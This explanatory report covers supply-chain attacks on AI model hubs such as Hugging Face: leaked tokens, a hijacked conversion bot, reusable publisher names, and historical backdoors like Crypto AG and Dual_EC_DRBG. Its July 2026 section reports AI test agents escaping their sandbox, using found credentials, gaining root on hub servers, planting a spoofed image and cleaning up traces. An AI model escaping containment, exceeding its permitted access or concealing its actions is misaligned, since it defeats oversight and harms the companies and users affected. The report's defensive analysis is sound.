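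These figures show how many downloads a hijacked bot could have affected, not how many models were altered. HiddenLayer detected no sign of compromise in the Google model, but it openly asked whether somebody else had found the weakness first. The question was fair because part of the problem had been on record for almost a year. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), which EleutherAI commissioned to review the safetensors software, listed the conversion program as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. The program displayed a warning about this danger to people who ran it on their own computers. In the public service, however, strangers chose the files, and the program ran alongside a token that owners across the hub trusted.

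The attacker would still have needed the owner to accept the file with the backdoored weights, but the owner would have had little reason to refuse. The request would have come from the hub's own bot and offered the model in a format that people had adopted for safety, and no one can tell whether billions of weights have changed by reading them.

Converting a model from pickle to safetensors, unlike quantising it, should leave every weight unchanged. A good way for owners to check a conversion is therefore to load both files on an isolated computer and have a program compare the weights. HiddenLayer advised owners to examine their repositories for tampering but did not say how many had. Before publishing, it contacted Hugging Face to give the company time to close the service or add safeguards, but its report does not mention a fix.

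### Publisher names that a stranger could register

A publisher who is still on the hub may notice a stolen token or a hijacked bot. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) examines what happens after a publisher has left. Saraf and Balassiano work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The hub allows only one account to hold a publisher name at any time, but Saraf and Balassiano found that it did not reserve the name after a publisher deleted its account. Anyone could then register the name and create a repository with the same model name as before. A program that requested the old model would receive the new account holder's model instead.

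They explain the risk with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, its model disappears, and clinics that download it by name get an error. Some will notice and switch to another model. If a stranger then recreates the name, any program that nobody has corrected will start working again, but with a different model.

Now suppose that another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the clinics' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger registers the old name and creates a model under it, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect. This version is the more dangerous of the two because the clinics' programs switch from the real model to the false one without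 an error or interruption.

The imitation may also go unreported to the hub, because a company that has closed its account may no longer exist or may not be watching. Anyone who checks only the publisher's name will find it correct.

Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, including several popular ones, that referred to models under names anyone could register. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a programmer might copy them without thinking about where the model came from. They don't give download figures for the affected models, so the number of people at risk is unknown. Publishers who delete their accounts have probably lost most of their users already, but a company whose models moved to a new owner when it was acquired has not.

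They report no case of a criminal or a state using the method. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a takeover would be hard to detect from outside. An investigator would have to know who had held the name before.

### Redistribution by Google and Microsoft

Saraf and Balassiano found that for some models in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, the platform fetched the model from Hugging Face by name when a customer deployed it, rather than using a stored copy. If a stranger had taken over the name, the customer got the stranger's model.

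Google's catalogue is the Model Garden in Vertex AI, its service for building and running AI models. A green tick beside a Hugging Face model meant only that Google had verified that the model could be deployed, but a customer could easily have thought it meant the model was safe. Among the ticked models, the researchers found several whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model under the old model's title, with code that would connect back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment in which it ran.

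The same attack worked in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. The researchers obtained the permissions of the deployed model's environment, which gave them initial access to a customer's Azure account. Google had confined the model to a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the customer's systems. The researchers removed their hostile code from the hub after each test.

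Both tests used malicious files, but altered weights would have travelled by the same route. They would also have been harder to contain, because a container can stop hostile code from reaching other systems but must still let the model's answers reach the customer. If the model's normal answers stayed as good as before, neither Google nor the customer would have had an obvious reason to investigate.

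This method would appeal to a state because nobody at Google or Microsoft would have had to cooperate. The companies only had to leave an entry in the catalogue after its publisher had gone. A ministry that would never download a model from an unknown account might well choose one from the catalogue of a company it already has a contract with. Saraf and Balassiano also found several reusable names on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists that offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, so a malicious model could have reached people who had never visited Hugging Face.

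Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and marks them as unverified, so customers cannot deploy them. This closes the route the researchers used, provided the scan detects the publisher's absence before somebody else takes the name. A stronger fix would be to record the exact version Google checked and deliver only that version, because it would not matter who held the name later. The researchers also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company. In September 2025, Unit 42 wrote that the risk still existed.

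Users can protect themselves through version pinning, which means specifying the version of a model they want instead of accepting the newest one. If a stranger recreates the repository, it will not contain the old version, so the download should fail. Pinning also protects users against later changes made with a stolen token, but it does not help if the version they chose already had a backdoor. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that organisations keep their own copy of a model once they have checked it, and that they search their code for references to models whose publishers have gone. A publisher's cryptographic signature would also reveal a change of owner, because the new owner would not have the old one's key.

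### The hub's current rules on names, tokens and changes

Hugging Face has clear rules for moving a model while its publisher's account exists. Under its *Repository Settings*, members of an organisation need write or admin rights to rename a repository. To move it to another organisation, they need admin rights in the old one and at least write rights in the new one. A user who wants to transfer a repository to another user has to ask the hub's staff.

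The rules for the publisher's own name are much less clear. Users can change their account name once themselves, and staff can make further changes. On the hub's forum, MaxwellMeyer asked to give his organisation the name his personal account was using. A staff member renamed the personal account and told him the organisation could now take the old name. The request was harmless because he controlled both accounts, but it shows that a name can pass from one account to another.

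In *How to change your username*, a forum thread from July 2026, a user who does not work for Hugging Face reviewed the public documentation on renaming an organisation. According to the documentation, a renamed repository redirects visitors from its old address. The user found no such assurance for a renamed organisation, and nothing on whether or for how long the hub reserves the old name. A company that renames its account therefore cannot tell from the documentation whether a stranger could later register the old name.

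GitHub has faced the same problem and permanently retires some combinations of owner and repository name, so nobody can create a new repository under them. When an account changes its name, GitHub also retires the old names of its public container images (packaged programs ready to run) that have more than 5,000 downloads. A similar rule on Hugging Face would prevent strangers from reusing the most widely used names, while leaving unused ones available.

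Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A read token lets its holder read everything its owner can read, and a write token also lets the holder change everything the owner can change. A fine-grained token works only for the resources the owner selects, such as one model. Hugging Face recommends fine-grained tokens for programs in regular use, and a separate token for each program, so that the owner can cancel one without disrupting the others.

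Anyone who finds a leaked token can now cancel it through the hub without rights over the account, and the owner receives an email. With this tool, Lanyado's team could have disabled all 1,681 tokens at once, without waiting for their owners to respond.

By default, though, an organisation still accepts broad tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators can require fine-grained tokens, or approve each one before it works, only on a paid Team or Enterprise plan. Permanently cutting off a member's token requires the Enterprise plan. A volunteer group with a popular model but no paid plan has to rely on all its members being careful. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) describes ready-made settings for fine-grained tokens, which the hub added in July 2026. They make a narrow token easier to create, but one of the options is still "Full Access".

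Publishers can best protect against a leaked token by not storing one. Since June 2026, publishers who release models through an automated build system no longer have to save a token there, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Instead, the build system proves its identity to the hub and receives a temporary token for that run. Hugging Face compares this arrangement to the one on PyPI, the public library of Python software, which warns its users that a weakness in the automated build process can be as serious as a stolen credential. An intruder who controls the process can publish through it, and the hub will accept the release as legitimate.

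Owners can also switch off pull requests for a repository, which would stop a hijacked bot from proposing changes. An insider or a thief who already has write permission could still change the repository directly. All of these controls determine who may change a model, but none tests whether the changed model behaves differently.

They also depend on the security of the hub. After intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company advised all users to replace their access tokens, the Russian magazine Xakep reported.

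## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. No state was involved, and the agents had no plan to spread a model. But the two companies have published an unusual amount about the intrusion, which makes it the best evidence so far of what an intruder can reach inside a large hub and how well the hub can tell afterwards what the intruder changed.

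### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the research model carried out most of the activity described below. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, agents escaped that environment on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks.

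On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the hub, and shared them with other agents. On Saturday 11 July, agents used a specially made dataset to break into the systems that process uploads and were soon running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single program to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

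Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but said the company did not know which model was driving the agents. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the intrusion lasted, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside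 Hugging Face.

### What the agents could reach

The agents ran code on 41 of the hub's production dataset workers, the programs that read uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. They had root access, meaning complete control of the machine, on at least one production server. OpenAI says the agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also had the 14 user credentials, which they had obtained without having to break into anything. Lanyado's team had also obtained user credentials without a break-in in 2023.

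According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys. The only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the benchmark. They also read some records of people's searches on the dataset server.

The agents came closest to the hub's own software on 13 July. They used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft pull request. This made the automated build system run a small piece of their code, which sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release. An intruder with other aims could have tried to get a less conspicuous change accepted. Depending on the program affected, that change might have let the intruder back in after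 Hugging Face had replaced every stolen credential.

### Whether anyone altered a model

In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the hub), and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The second claim is stronger because Hugging Face makes those files itself, and there are few enough of them to compare each one with its source code or build records. It did not make the roughly three million models on the hub and has no independent record of what each publisher meant to upload, so it can only look for unauthorized changes.

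The disclosure gives the result of that search but not the method. The hub's version history and the hashes it stores for large files would have helped. Staff could have listed the models that changed during the intrusion and looked for changes made with stolen credentials. If somebody had altered a stored file without creating a new version, the file would no longer match its hash. An intruder with enough control might also change the recorded hash, and then only a comparison with a copy kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

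Hugging Face also had some of the intruders' own logs, which investigators of a break-in rarely get. The agents had been working from a server outside both companies, and Hugging Face's staff retrieved the logs from it while they were stopping the intrusion. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, they matched these logs against records from the dataset workers and other parts of the platform. They concluded that the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages apart from the five datasets. OpenAI had run the agents, so it could investigate from its own side. Its description of the intrusion includes writes to datasets and the change to the private source repository, but no altered model.

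The break-in very likely altered no models. Both companies had reasons to play the incident down, but they were working from partly separate records, and the agents had no apparent reason to change anyone's weights.

The same words would be less reassuring after an intrusion by a state. Hugging Face first used them only three days after cutting off the agents, when it did not know who was behind the intrusion and had not finished assessing the damage to customers. Dubach calls the company's conclusions "bounded findings" because they apply only to the logs and machines it examined. He notes, for example, that the agents may have had the access to ship an unauthorised package even if the company found that none shipped.

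*Dead drops in public*, an SC Media article by a security company, similarly points out that the official accounts are reconstructed from what the intrusion left in logging systems. The company independently recovered 510 files that the agents had stored in two public repositories on the hub. The files included stolen data and the agents' own tools, but their upload times covered only about eight and a half hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also lists cleaning up among the agents' actions. Had they cleaned up more thoroughly, investigators would have had less evidence.

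Those two repositories also show that the agents wrote to the public hub. They used public datasets to send commands to the machines they controlled and to store what they took. Hugging Face's finding must therefore mean that the agents did not change other people's published work.

Even that is difficult to establish for the 14 user credentials, because a change made with one of them would have looked like the owner's own and left no trace on the dataset workers. Once Hugging Face had identified the accounts, it could examine them and ask the owners about any change that looked odd. OpenAI also described an episode in May, which it had no evidence to connect with the July intrusion. Agents on an unrelated research task had found six exposed user tokens and used them to create a repository on the hub. One agent then used a token to set up a small application there that relayed web traffic.

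### What an intruder after the weights would still have needed

The agents broke into machines that process datasets. OpenAI's description does not make clear whether any credential they took there could be used to change a stored model file. To replace a model's weights, an intruder would have needed either such a credential or write access to the account of the model's publisher. Fourteen accounts chosen at random would probably not have included the publisher of a model that the intruder's target used.

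The intruder would also have needed the altered weights ready in advance, since two and a half days is not long to train a backdoor into a large model and check that the model still works as well as before. A state could do this fairly easily, because the original weights are public and its engineers could prepare the replacement months before a break-in.

Hiding the replacement is the harder part. A new version appears in the repository's history, and the publisher's staff know whether they made it. An unexplained new version looks suspicious if nobody has updated the model for two years, but it would attract less attention among frequent updates to a recent release. Many publishers probably never check, though, and after the intrusion Hugging Face had to ask its users to review recent activity on their accounts.

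A similar substitution happened inside OpenAI's own network, which had an internal mirror, a server that keeps local copies of outside software. From 9 July, agents tried to store their own container image on the mirror under the name of a trusted one, and they succeeded. A system that requested the trusted image could then have received theirs, even though the real image on its publisher's site was unchanged. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had fetched the false copy. Companies that keep models on an internal mirror face the same danger, and the hub's version history would not reveal the substitution because nothing on the hub would have changed.

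The altered model would then have to stay in place until the target downloaded it. For a popular model, a weekend might be enough. According to The AI Wire's figures, programs fetch all-MiniLM-L6-v2 about 7 million times a day, or about 18 million times in the two and a half days that the agents spent inside Hugging Face. Far fewer organisations would have received the altered file, because the same organisations make repeat requests. Once Hugging Face found the change, it could have restored the previous version, but copies already downloaded would have stayed altered.

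A state's operators would also have tried to attract less attention. The agents took thousands of actions over a few days, including many that a careful human would not have risked. Hugging Face noticed the agents, but that is only weak evidence that it would notice someone who broke in quietly and made a single change.

### How Hugging Face noticed, and what it changed

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security records. Several warnings together revealed the intrusion. The agents had begun running commands on a Saturday and lost their access on the Monday. The company has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

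OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and made repairs. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

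The companies connected the two cases by comparing credentials. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service.

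A state would not have contacted Hugging Face to share what it knew. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the intruder from the server name, but a state's operators would have taken care not to leave an identifying name. Schneier observes that if the model had been Chinese and from a Chinese company, the intrusion would have been an international crisis. For the first four days after the disclosure, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that the model came from a Chinese company.

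To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting many real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. GLM-5.2 helped decode most of the agents' encrypted material and reconstruct the timeline. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems in the process. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before they need it.

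The advice is good, but following it means relying on a model that nobody can fully check for backdoors. The investigators used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help work out what the intruder had done. Running it on private servers kept the evidence confidential, but would not have stopped a backdoored model from leaving a particular kind of action out of its summary. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 did this, and Hugging Face could check its output against ordinary logs. An organisation investigating a suspected state intrusion would do well to repeat at least part of the analysis with an unrelated model or by hand.

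Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the affected credentials. It tightened the controls on what may run on its clusters and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, attributed the attack to mistakes in how systems were designed and implemented, according to Insider.gr's *Η Nvidia εξαγοράζει τη Hugging Face έναντι 12,9 δισ. δολαρίων*.

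Outside specialists mostly agreed that the weaknesses were ordinary. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that systems for processing datasets get almost no security scrutiny, because companies treat them as plumbing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends long-established precautions:

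- isolate any system that runs code
- give each program only the access it needs
- use credentials that expire quickly
- watch for automated accounts that behave strangely

Hubs are unusually exposed to this risk because their business is processing strangers' files. The conversion service that HiddenLayer had shown to be vulnerable two years earlier had the same fault of handling untrusted uploads on a machine that held valuable credentials.

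### Nvidia's planned purchase of the hub

On 3 September 2026, less than two months after the intrusion, the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale needs regulators' approval. In early December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

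Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that he also said Nvidia's infrastructure and engineering would improve the hub's reliability, safety and model evaluation. These promises are general so far. The hub has more than 18 million users, and its security team has just dealt with an intruder working at machine speed. A richer owner could pay for more staff and better weekend monitoring, and could check far more of the models on the site.

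Supporters also argue that the purchase could strengthen the open-source side of the US industry against Chinese competition (The Indian Express, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026). Delangue seems to have been persuaded too, since according to Huang he approached Nvidia himself while considering Hugging Face's future.

Delangue had previously been wary of this kind of deal. He turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Rival chip makers use the hub to test and distribute software for their own hardware, and they may be less willing to rely on it once Nvidia owns it. Nvidia could keep its promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips.

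US antitrust officials share some of these concerns. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. It has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, including some relevant to national security. Specialists had worried about their future access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. The inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

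Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would also affect how easily someone could detect a tampered model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the hub. Nvidia also adapts other developers' models, and Delangue said that Hugging Face had used Nvidia's version of a Chinese model while responding to the July break-in. At present, Nvidia's own files and the hub's record of what Nvidia uploaded belong to separate companies, so an intruder who altered a model would have to deceive both companies. If one company's administrators controlled both the files and the record, a single break-in or dishonest employee might be enough to hide the change. Nvidia could avoid this by keeping the hub's systems and staff separate from its own, but Tom's Hardware reports that the Hugging Face team will join Nvidia's organisation.

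Government influence over the hub could also grow. Nvidia needs US export licences to sell its most advanced chips in some countries, which gives the US government leverage over Nvidia that it does not have over an independent hub. Nvidia warned in a filing with the US securities regulator that government restrictions might harm the Hugging Face platform. If such restrictions removed Chinese models from the hub, people who still wanted them would have to download them elsewhere, possibly from sites with poorer records and fewer checks. A government could also use its leverage over Nvidia to ask for secret help with a particular model or customer. There is no sign that any government has asked either company for this, though intelligence agencies have obtained such help from companies that sold encryption.

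## Suppliers that secretly served intelligence agencies: Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company, and most of its customers received machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. It is the longest and best-documented known case of a supplier secretly working for a state.

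The record of the Crypto AG operation comes from two internal histories: a 96-page CIA account finished in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. Miller (2020) described both in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Neither government disputed that the documents were genuine. The Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services (GPDel) also obtained the CIA history. In its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepted the history as authentic but noted that some of its details about Switzerland are wrong. Both histories are written from the point of view of the people who designed the operation, so their claims of success deserve some caution.

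### How two intelligence agencies came to own Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, had made his fortune supplying a portable cipher machine to the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951, over dinner in Washington with his friend William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist, he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker models, and the United States would compensate him for lost sales. Hagelin was not yet selling sabotaged machines.

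That began in the 1960s, when cipher machines became electronic and Hagelin needed help with the new technology. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, saw that a circuit could produce characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto AG released the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but it could decode them in seconds when it might otherwise have taken months.

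Hagelin was by then nearly 80, and the CIA worried about what would happen when he sold the company or died. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, the West German foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million, each paying half. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that didn't name their holders. The BND agreed in September 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million, though Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994.

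### Who inside the company knew

Crypto AG had about 400 employees at its peak, according to Swissinfo, and only a few of them would have known about the spying. When the agencies took over, one member of the board, who also ran the company from day to day, knew of the CIA's involvement. His successors as chief executive also knew. The salesmen and engineers did not.

The engineers were the hardest people to deceive, because they could see that the algorithms were weak. The designs came from an outside source, which managers let them believe was Siemens, a consultant to the firm. When the engineers found flaws, their superiors often stopped them from fixing them. Peter Frutiger, an engineer who suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, apparently fixed the Syrian government's machines on his own initiative. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic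 messages, and in 1977 the chief executive dismissed Frutiger. The CIA was furious, because it would have preferred to keep him quiet by keeping him on the payroll.

A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested the firm's machines and concluded that they could break one by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read messages encrypted with it. Managers noticed only after fifty machines with her design had come off the production line. They sold those machines to banks and put the weak algorithm back into the rest.

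The agencies wanted a technical insider whom the engineers would not contradict, so in 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and installed him as scientific adviser. Every six weeks he secretly met cryptologists from the NSA and its German counterpart, then presented their designs to the company as his own. The agencies required that any weakness in the rigged algorithms be undetectable by the usual statistical tests and, if found, be "easily masked as implementation or human errors". After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the company's machines.

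### How the operation came out

Suspicion of Crypto AG was old and fairly widespread. The Soviet Union and China never bought from it, and Friedman's letters to Hagelin had been available to researchers since the 1970s. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described the contents of Libyan messages, which alarmed Iran because it knew Libya used the same machines. Six years later, Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. He came home suspicious and started talking to journalists.

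Swiss television covered the case in 1994, and the Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 on contacts between the NSA and the company. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran, which had arrested the salesman, resumed buying almost at once. The operation continued until 2018, when the owners liquidated the company. Nobody publicly proved the CIA's ownership until journalists obtained the internal histories in 2020.

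GPDel reports that Swiss foreign intelligence had reliable information from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported weak machines. The service did not warn the customers or its own ministers. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the messages too, and later did this with American consent. Swiss federal police investigated the firm's ownership for part of this time and closed their inquiry without establishing who owned it. A government that discovers a backdoor therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it, and may start using it.

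### The equations of Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Computers usually get these numbers from a generator, a procedure that turns a short random seed into a long stream of bits. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published a standard with four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

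Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a huge but finite set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. Multiplying a point *P* by a number *s* means adding *s* copies of *P* together. A computer can do this quickly even if *s* has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and the result, *sP*.

The standard gives two public points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps one secret number, its state *s*. With *x*(*A*) for the first coordinate of a point *A*, each step consists of two calculations:

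- output: *r*ᵢ = *x*(*s*ᵢ*Q*), without its first 16 bits
- next state: *s*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*(*s*ᵢ*P*)

On the most common curve, each output is 240 bits (30 bytes) long. It does not reveal the state, because recovering the state would mean working backwards from *s*ᵢ*Q* to *s*ᵢ.

Suppose somebody knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. Such a number always exists on this curve, and whoever chooses *P* and *Q* can choose *e* first and calculate a matching pair. Suppose also that someone who knows *e* sees a single output, *r*₁, and wants to predict the next one.

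Sixteen bits of the coordinate are missing, so there are 65,536 possibilities to try. About half of them are not coordinates of any point on the curve. Each of the others gives a candidate point *A*, and for the right candidate *A* = *s*₁*Q*. (It may come out as the mirror image of that point, but the two have the same first coordinate, so the result is the same.) Multiplying by *e* gives

*eA* = *e*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*eQ*) = *s*₁*P*

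and the first coordinate of *s*₁*P* is *s*₂, the generator's next state. From *s*₂ the eavesdropper can calculate *r*₂ and every output after it. The wrong candidates predict a different *r*₂, so a couple of further bytes of output are usually enough to rule them out.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not know *e* for the standard's points, so they tested the attack on points they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough every time. They pointed out that the standard did not explain where *Q* came from and that whoever had chosen it might know *e*, but they did not accuse anyone. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving *Q* from a public text by a method anyone could repeat, because then nobody would know *e*.

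No one outside the NSA has proved that it kept *e*. In September 2013, however, the New York Times reported on NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, which appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and had eventually become the standard's sole editor. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, which it later withdrew.

### The payment to RSA and the change at Juniper

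A weak generator is useful to an intelligence agency only if people use it, and cryptographers already disliked Dual_EC_DRBG because it was slow. But RSA, an American security company, made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their own products. In December 2013, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, citing two people familiar with the contract, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the whole previous year. RSA adopted the generator before NIST had approved it, and according to Menn, the NSA then used this early adoption to argue for approval.

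RSA said it "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and had kept it because NIST endorsed it. RSA could have signed a contract and taken payment without contradicting this denial, provided it did not know of the flaw. Some of the former employees Menn interviewed thought the government had misled the company, and he reported that business managers had handled the deal. It is harder to explain why RSA kept the generator as its default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

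If RSA's account is true, the NSA got its generator into other companies' products without anyone at RSA knowing what it was for. The request looked like an ordinary commercial one from an agency with a good reputation in cryptography.

Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its ScreenOS firewalls in 2008. It used its own point *Q* and said that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it, but a programming error meant the second generator never ran. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with another point. Juniper discovered the change in late 2015. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that anyone who knew the number behind the new point could decrypt a customer's private network traffic by listening to it. The intruder had to change little more than one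 constant, because Juniper's design already contained everything else the attack needed. *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers and U.S. Role* (Bloomberg, 2021) attributed the change to a group linked to the Chinese government.

Somebody else benefited from a mechanism that was probably meant for the NSA alone, as the Swiss had benefited from Crypto AG's weak machines. A backdoor in a model carries a similar risk. An outsider who learns the trigger can use it, and an intruder at the developer could train in a different trigger.

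### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Russian intelligence officers broke into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software many large organisations use to manage their networks. Nobody at SolarWinds is known to have helped them. They placed a program on the system that turns source code into finished software, and the program added a backdoor to each new version. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update, starting in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, but the intruders followed up in only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. In December the security company FireEye noticed that somebody had registered an extra phone for an employee's login, traced its own break-in back to Orion and told the public.

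XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer maintained it. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers. The release had reached test versions of several Linux systems by late March, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why logins were taking about half a second too long and found the backdoor. Jia Tan's patience suggests that a state was responsible, but nobody has established who was behind the name.

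| Case | Who knew | Lifetime | Reach | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Chief executives, a technical adviser and a few others; officers of several intelligence services | About 50 years, from the first rigged model in 1967 | Most of the company's government customers, in over 120 countries | Suspicion for decades; proof from leaked histories in 2020 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | An unknown number at the NSA; RSA denies knowing | About nine years as RSA's default | Products built with BSAFE, and some others | Outsiders described the possibility in 2007; leaked memos supported it in 2013 |
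| SolarWinds | The intruders | About nine months | Up to 18,000 customers, of whom about 110 were exploited | A victim investigated its own break-in |
| XZ Utils | Whoever ran the Jia Tan account | About five weeks, after more than two years of preparation | Test versions of several Linux systems | An engineer investigated slow logins |

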